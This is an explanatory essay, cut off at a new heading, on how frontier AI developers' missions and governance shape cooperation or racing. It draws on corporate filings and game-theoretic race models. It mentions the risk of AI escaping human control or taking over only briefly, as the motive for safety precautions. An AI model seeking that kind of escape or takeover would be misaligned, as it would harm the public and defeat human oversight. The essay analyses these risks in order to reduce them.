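# How differences in mission and governance among AI developers affect cooperation and conflict

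## The developers and how they differ

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and computing power. They also share risks, because a serious accident at one could harm the public and damage trust in all the others. They differ widely in who controls them and how they release their models. A charity controls one, and a single founder controls another. One publishes its best models for anyone to run, while others only sell access. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies and states direct this technology, ask whether such differences push developers towards conflict or leave them room to cooperate.

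On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its close rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for different limits on AI progress. OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as the main yardstick. It wanted developers to agree on common standards but did not say who would enforce them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. The government could also block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier favoured an industry-wide standards body and that Elon Musk had wanted competitors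 to review one another's models before release.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that all seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI and that Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter. Ignorance of each other's views therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two companies. Their different purposes and structures may explain some of it, and so may commercial interest, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

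### Cooperation and conflict

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a company "cooperates" when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level and "defects" when it lets that investment fall below that level. Companies can therefore agree not to compete by cutting safety work while still competing hard over research. All three authors worked at OpenAI, whose summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), added that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will do the same. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the summary, later co-founded Anthropic.

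From here on, cooperation means rivals taking joint or mutually conditional steps that make all of them safer while they go on competing, which is a little narrower than the 2019 sense. A developer that takes care regardless of what its rivals do is behaving responsibly but not yet cooperating. Two recent delays are examples. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company made its delay depend on the other's, though each delay could become a first step toward cooperation if rivals matched it.

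Conflict means actions by which one developer tries to constrain, damage or outrun another in ways that harm both or the public. Ordinary rivalry does not qualify. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war hurts the firms involved but mostly helps their customers. They also note that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from joining forces in harmful ways, such as fixing prices. Price fixing does not count as cooperation here because it makes nobody safer. Defection and conflict overlap, but a company can skimp on testing with no rival in mind, and it can campaign for a rule that hobbles a competitor while its own testing stays excellent.

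Why would a company that prefers safe development fail to practise it? Askell and colleagues treat the matter as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by defecting. They identify five conditions that make such a problem easier to solve, and a simple inequality ties the five together. Let *p* be a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the value to the company of both being careful, *b* the value of being careful alone, *c* the value of cutting corners while the rival is careful, and *d* the value of both cutting corners. Caution is the better choice when

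*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The five conditions are high trust (*p*), high shared upside (*a*), low exposure (a *b* that is not too painful), low advantage (*c*) and low shared downside (*d*). If *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1, cutting corners is the better choice at every level of trust. If a penalty lowers *c* from 4 to 2, caution becomes the better choice once the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. OpenAI's summary gives real cases of this kind. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so none had much to fear from a rival who kept using it. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators funded a private inspector of their own plants because a failure at one had hurt them all.

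Askell and colleagues mostly assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this but used it as a worst case, and they expected other motives to push companies towards caution and rarely away from it. Developers with different missions and structures provide a test of that expectation.

### Four differences

A developer's mission is the purpose it publicly or legally says it exists to serve. Its conduct is what it does, and the two need separate evidence. Some statements of mission carry far more weight than others. Anthropic (2026) describes its work at the foot of its web pages as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", a line it could change at any time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, reports a purpose that is in its certificate of incorporation and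 that its directors must take into account. Companies also reveal aims in places where they make no promise to the public. One of Elon Musk's share awards at SpaceX pays out only if the company founds a Mars colony of at least a million people and reaches a series of stock-market values, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*.

The companies and their critics disagree about how the companies have behaved. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The last point applies to every company here, because a sacrifice is weak evidence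 of motive if the company had no real choice. OpenAI cites its September pause, but *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) concluded that a year of the company's behaviour had shown that it would not put its nonprofit mission ahead of profit.

A sincere mission can also speed up a race, and this is where the 2019 expectation looks weakest. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a reason unrelated to profit. He also concedes that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example works better when the company is in front, and that being in front accelerates the whole field.

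A developer's governance structure is the legal form, ownership and appointment rights that determine who can direct, overrule or dismiss its leaders. Ownership is the part people most easily mistake for the whole. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27%. The Foundation has more power despite its smaller stake, because it alone appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares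 would have to be voted in favour.

Governance affects cooperation because cooperation depends on whether rivals can trust each other's promises. A promise is more credible if investors or a new chief executive could not easily drop it or overrule the people who made it.

Openness is how much of a system a developer lets outsiders have and use. In its strongest common form, the developer releases open weights, the trained model's parameters, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Transparency is how much a developer discloses about what it is doing, including its test results, risk assessments and failures. A company could release a model's weights and disclose almost nothing about how it tested the model. Developers also disclose information without releasing their models. OpenAI published its record of perplexity over time, despite the record's competitive sensitivity, and did not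 need to release the models. Amodei reports that Anthropic, whose models remain closed, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Transparency probably matters more for cooperation between rivals, because a competitor who wants to know whether a developer is keeping its word needs facts about the developer's behaviour and has little use for its weights.

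Development is the work of creating new capability, and deployment pace is how quickly a developer puts that capability to use, internally or with the public. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a model, which delayed development rather than the release of a finished model. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, but that power does not by itself stop anyone from training the next model. Internal use blurs the distinction between deployment and development. One of Amodei's proposals, as Common Dreams describes it, is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The rule would restrict deployment inside the company in order to slow development.

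A developer loses more by being cautious alone when a rival moves fast. If a competitor can take its customers during a six-week delay, *b* in the inequality above drops, and the developer needs much more trust before it will wait. This assumes that the first company to arrive gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues explicitly call this an assumption, since late entrants can often learn from a front-runner's research and mistakes.

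### The legal terms

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its stated purpose and may not pay it out as profit to founders, directors or members. It therefore has no shareholders and cannot raise billions by selling stakes in itself. It can, however, own shares in a for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research.

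Board directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty. In an ordinary business corporation they owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and in a charity they owe them to the charitable purpose. TIME explains that OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 because they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Conflicts arise when one person sits on two boards with different duties. The *OpenAI Report Card* counted eleven directors at the OpenAI Foundation in October 2026, nine of whom also sat on the board of the company the Foundation controls. It calls this a structural conflict of interest. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

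A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, as Anthropic explains in its filing to investors, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. Because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, it permits directors to accept lower profits more than it forces them to. Not For Private Gain says that without a controlling nonprofit, only shareholders would have recourse if a PBC grossly disregarded its mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required a stricter rule for OpenAI's PBC, whose directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

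Dual-class shares separate voting power from financial stake. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders hold Class B shares with ten. A founder who holds only Class B shares needs just over one-eleventh of the company, about 9%, to outvote everyone else combined. Anthropic has taken this separation further. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. A single share, held jointly by the seven founders, will carry 50.1% of the general vote and no right to any profit. Investors who bought every other voting share would still have only 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

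### Six developers compared

The table covers six developers. For OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the legal form and the rules on removing the chief executive come from company documents and reporting on them from October 2025 to November 2026. Entries marked 2025 describe that year and may be out of date. SpaceX is included because Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into it in 2026, as CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports.

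| Developer | Stated mission | Legal form | Who can remove the chief executive | Openness of the best models (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | Closed; open weights for two smaller models |
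| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation; filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public | The board, most of whose members a trust elects and can remove | Closed |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company with dual-class shares | Alphabet, where two founders hold most of the votes | Closed; open weights for smaller models |
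| Meta (2025) | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Listed company with dual-class shares | The board, which Mark Zuckerberg's votes elect | Open weights |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Understand the universe (xAI, 2025) | Texas corporation with dual-class shares | Holders of Class B shares, in effect Musk himself | Closed; open weights for some older models |
| DeepSeek (2025) | Pursue AGI out of curiosity | Private Chinese company | Its founder and controlling owner, Liang Wenfeng, who runs it | Open weights |

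The three missions at the top of the table are almost the same: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise to benefit humanity. Their missions alone would not have let a reader predict that OpenAI and Anthropic would want different limits and different enforcers. The columns on control and openness distinguish the companies much better.

The column on removal shows formal rights, which can fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to act through the directors it elects, which takes longer and needs their agreement.

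SpaceX is unusual even among companies with a dominant founder. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) explains that boards of companies with dual-class shares can normally still formally dismiss a chief executive, even where the founder could then replace the board. SpaceX, however, told investors that only Class B holders can remove Musk. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, called the provision "not common".

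SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, a category that exempts a business from some of the exchange's governance requirements. SpaceX's chief executive controls that company. Anthropic's trust controls Anthropic, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It has put off a stock-market listing for this year while it continues its safety work, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

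## How rivals' aims affect the safety of a race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise much the same thing, yet the leaders of each might be sorry to see either of the others build AGI first. This matters because a developer that can't accept losing will take more risks to win. Researchers can model how much it matters with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models for real companies, but the models are still useful for finding out which differences between developers would make a race dangerous.

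### Enmity between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner switches its system on.

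A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) defines the same quantity as the opportunity cost of losing, so it includes lost profit and influence as well as fear of what the rival would do with its AI.

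Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen a safety level of *s*. The trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays when

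*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. If it were any more careful, the trailing team would win by taking fewer precautions.

If the leading team has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. With the same abilities and technology, an enmity of 0.5 lowers its safety level to 0.4, and an enmity of 1 lowers it to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

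Emery-Xu and colleagues' version also gives the trailing team's choice, which is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e* whenever the leader's safety is below 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the trailing team chooses 0.2, a gap of exactly Δ. The model supports the argument that a careful developer should stay in front so that it can be careful without losing the race, but a lead of 0.2 lets it choose only 0.2 more safety than a reckless rival.

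Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing profits could also help, because a company that receives part of its rival's winnings loses less when the rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the model to firms to examine this idea, and some people hope profit caps will help for the same reason.

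Two companies that both promise to benefit humanity could still have an enmity near 1 if each expects the other to take the whole market or to hand too much power to one person. A sincere mission can also raise enmity towards a particular rival. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies a very high *e* towards those states, whatever happens to Anthropic's profits. The formula uses a single *e* for every pair of teams. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that enmity could differ between teams but did not work out that case.

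Enmity is also easy to confuse with doubt that a rival will be careful. A developer may race because it expects its rival to be careless, even if it would not mind the rival succeeding safely. Such a developer would need evidence about the rival's actual safety practices, since shared aims would not ease its concern.

### More teams and more information

In the model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, μ. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is then μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

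1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With μ at 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it to 83%, the same reduction as removing three of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can do harm. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

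| μ and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 1.5, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but the most dangerous level of information differs between them. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are.

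The original model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, which sets how much a small lead counts. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because in less decisive races cutting corners barely improves a team's chances, so teams have little reason to do it. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge became safer when *m* reached 6.

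Their historical examples come from states. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, but the Soviet lead did not exist. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, because the Soviet achievement was real. The United States was only months behind, and the public demonstration set off the Space Race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, since the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

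Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as successive language models seem to be. If so, publishing exact capabilities could make a close AI race worse, because rivals that learn how strong a developer is may be tempted to rush. This doesn't justify secrecy about everything, since rivals have less reason to rush if they learn that the developer is keeping its safety promises. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

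Two other changes to the model matter for AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing side's precautions count as well, since a failed test can also cause a disaster. They found that the more those precautions counted, the more dangerous the race became, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version probably fits AI companies better than the original, since several of them run powerful models at the same time. The second change concerns the gap between rivals. In the original model, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states over time, found that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that study. A state that is far behind and dreads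 losing presumably has little to gain by waiting until the technology is safe.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a simpler kind of model, each developer chooses either to be careful or to go fast. The table shows one developer's payoffs from the earlier numerical example, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
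| Go fast | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast), so both go fast and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

In the earlier example, a penalty cut the value of going fast alone from 4 to 2. A change in aims could have the same effect, because a developer that would be content with its rival's success gains less by overtaking it. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, though going fast is still the best reply to a fast one. Game theorists call this an assurance game or Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

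How much trust does a developer need? By the earlier inequality, it should be careful once it thinks the chance of a careful rival is above

(*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

Here *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 2 and *d* is 1, so the developer does better by being careful only if the probability that its rival will be careful is above one half, as before. If the developer would hate to lose to this rival, so that being careful alone is worth −2 instead of 0, that probability must be above three quarters. Enmity can therefore prevent cooperation even when the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

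One developer with the old payoffs is enough to prevent the better outcome. Suppose developer A values going fast alone at 2 and developer B values it at 4. B goes fast whatever A does. A can predict this, so it goes fast too, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Both end up with 1, the same result as if A had B's payoffs.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) has a similar result for a contest in which players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. In any stable outcome where nobody chooses at random, all players pick the same level of restriction, even if some care much more than others about avoiding catastrophe. If this holds for AI companies, an observer could not tell which ones care more about avoiding catastrophe by comparing their safety levels.

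Suspicion alone can do similar damage. Suppose A and B both have the gentler payoffs, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has the old ones. Each will hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too, and only a well-meaning rival, which it considers 60% likely, might do so. Each must therefore be at least five-sixths sure that a well-meaning rival will hold back, even though that rival has the same doubts. So developers that share a mission may still fail to cooperate if they doubt each other's aims.

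*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies distrust between two firms with identical payoffs. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. When the risk is low, a firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Hassabis and Amodei both described that preference in January 2026, when each said he would favour a slowdown if all competitors joined in.

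If the firms can observe each other perfectly, the race ends at the point where a firm left racing alone would choose to stop. Whichever firm stops first knows that the other will notice and follow. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, this reasoning fails, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop racing. When firms have little trust in each other, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

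### Does a shared catastrophe restrain anyone?

Whether the real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is a matter of dispute, and much of the dispute concerns a disaster that would hurt everybody. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, supposes that whoever builds superintelligence first gains *W*, that the loser gets *L*, and that with probability *q* the new AI ruins both at a cost of *D*. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone can expect

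(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*,

which is below 0 once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that point, nobody wants to build if the other side holds back, and the race is a Stag Hunt. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more highly than this, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. A leader who values winning as much as ruin would need a *q* above 50%.

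The loser's payoff, *L*, does not appear in the threshold, so fear of losing cannot turn this Stag Hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it makes being careful alone worse, so each side needs more trust in the other before it will be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from similar assumptions. Because a catastrophe would hit every player, the risk cancels out of each player's decision, and they all race as if it did not exist.

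Both results can be right because they assume different things about what the rival will do. In the forum post's model, if the other side will build anyway, a player gets ½(1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*) − *qD* by building and (1 − *q*)*L* − *qD* by holding back. Both payoffs include *qD*, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the other side would hold back, *qD* appears only in the payoff from building, and a large enough *D* outweighs any prize. A shared danger therefore restrains a developer only if it believes its own restraint could prevent the danger.

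The cancellation also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases several kinds of risk and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing may be against a country's own interest even when its rival keeps racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, allows for extra risk in a model of two countries. In the model, both countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

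### What developers can change

Rivals' aims affect several of the five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues identified. Their 2019 paper treats enmity as part of exposure, because a developer that is careful alone may lose the race to a rival it opposes. Enmity probably also affects advantage, because overtaking a rival is worth less to a developer that doesn't mind the rival's success.

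Other obstacles to cooperation have little to do with aims. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder, which is consistent with the effect of Δ in the race model. They also worry about companies that disagree over how dangerous a system is. The less worried company sees less harm in cutting corners, and the more worried one expects this, so it trusts its rival less and fears the consequences more. This can happen even when both companies have the same mission.

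A company that trusts its rival more is more likely to be careful itself, which gives the rival more reason to trust it. Suspicion builds in the same way. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate early, to establish trust and avoid retaliation, so Askell and colleagues think that one-off games like the one in the table above make the problem look harder than it is. They add that some forgiveness is useful, because a company may neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken an agreement.

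Askell and colleagues recommended four remedies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Correcting beliefs is the easiest remedy if rivals have overestimated how far their interests conflict, but it does not help if they have judged the conflict correctly. In that case somebody has to change the payoffs, which need to change less in a Stag Hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. They point out that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but not the reverse.

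### Market structure and resources

A race can become dangerous even when the rivals have the same aims. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work.

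With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. The study identifies a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though it has negative expected value for them. In a simplified example, the winner gains 1 if doom is avoided, every firm loses 3 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 10%. With two equal firms, each expects 0.45 from the prize and a loss of 0.3 from doom, for a net gain of 0.15. With five firms, each expects only 0.18 from the prize, for a net loss of 0.12. But a firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of 0.3 if the others continue. Dziuda described such firms as reasoning that they will suffer the catastrophe whether or not they compete, so they may as well hope to win. The danger is greater in the study than in this example because extra firms also raise the chance of doom.

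The effect of money and computing power depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also reduce the chance of doom because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but in a crowded market extra resources raise that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk if only a few developers remain. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that are left. They also found that a cautious public project could improve the outcome.

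The Chicago study offers a reason for optimism about individual restraint that the two-by-two prisoner's dilemma does not. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. Because the commitment has to be credible, a developer's governance structure matters even when its aims are the same as its rivals'. The result also affects how to interpret companies' requests for regulation, since a firm may want common rules to relieve the pressure to keep up. In that case, its request is poor evidence that its mission is unusually public-spirited.

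### Races with no finish line

In most of these models, the race ends when somebody wins, but the AI race may not. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies might face a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no single prize at the end. They still expected pressure to hurry in such a race, especially while the gap between companies was small. But losing the lead for six months would be far less serious if a company always had another chance to regain it, so the company would have less reason to take risks.

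*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of this kind between two firms. Each firm earns continuous profits, which grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Each can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

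If the firms race side by side at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If they advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they face no risk. Racing is therefore worse for both when the effective rate of disaster is higher than (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if profits grow by 20% a year under racing and safety advances at half of full speed, racing adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth. Both firms then do better at the pace of safety if the disaster rate is above 10% a year.

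Either of two rival firms might gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that when risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, either racing or pacing (holding to a safe pace) can be stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. The firms can keep pacing without government enforcement, partly because each knows that breaking away would start a race. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't remove the possibility of a race.

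Secrecy makes pacing harder. When Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, a longer delay made breaking away more attractive because the firm could build a bigger lead before its rival responded. This reverses the 2013 finding that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. The difference is that teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while firms in the newer one can watch each other and react. Frontier developers release models every few months and adjust to one another's releases, so the newer assumption seems closer to their situation.

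The firms in this model care only about their own profits, including any they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also counted some of the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and both firms would race under fewer conditions. So a sincere concern for the public could make a race safer even if the rivals were no friendlier to each other. Armstrong and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because it represents a team's aims only by how much the team minds losing.

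## What a stated mission commits a developer to

Companies that care about the public could race more safely than companies that care only about profit, but a lot depends on whether each could accept another's victory. Two developers with the same mission can still have different values and so rank the same outcomes differently. They can disagree about risks, such as how likely an advanced AI is to escape human control. They can also disagree about how careful each company will be during the race and what its leaders will do with their power afterwards, and so about whom to trust to lead.

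The published missions are too short to reveal these differences. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the near-identical promises of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of them specifies how much risk a director should accept. Companies can also rewrite their missions. In 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence that does not mention safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

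### Two sincere developers

Suppose companies A and B both sincerely want AGI to benefit all of humanity, and each has concluded that it must win the race to build it. Their values may still differ, because "benefit all of humanity" can mean many things. A might want to give powerful AI to as many people as possible, while B might want to withhold the most dangerous capabilities. Different beliefs about risk could also explain why each thinks it must win. If A puts the chance of disaster at 2% and B puts it at 20%, B will think A is reckless, and A will think B is holding back medical cures for no good reason.

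Even if the two companies want the same future and agree on how dangerous the technology is, each can still conclude that it must win if it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose A believes that humanity has a 90% chance of benefiting if A wins carefully, and a 60% chance if B does. Cutting corners lowers the winner's chance of benefiting humanity by 5 percentage points, but raises a company's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 70%. The table shows A's estimate of the chance that humanity benefits.

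| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 75% | 65.5% |
| A cuts corners | 77.5% | 70% |

A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. B trusts itself more than it trusts A, so it makes the same calculation, and both cut corners. Each company then estimates a 70% chance of a good outcome, down from 75% if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither company cares about profit. The dilemma disappears if each trusts the other as much as itself. If a careful victory by either has a 90% chance of going well, cutting corners alone lowers A's estimate of a good outcome from 90% to 86.5%.

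The remaining disagreement between A and B is therefore about which company is more trustworthy. At least one of them is mistaken, and evidence about their conduct could in principle show which. In practice, each knows its own intentions much better than its rival's.

Distrust can also extend to any winner. In September 2026, Altman warned that AI could go catastrophically wrong in two ways: people could lose control to AI, or one person or company could gain extraordinary power. He wanted no single lab to gain outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That principle would rule out a decisive victory by any lab, including OpenAI. Somebody who holds it would dislike a decisive victory by even a careful rival, and the race model counts that dislike as enmity.

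### The promise to stop and assist

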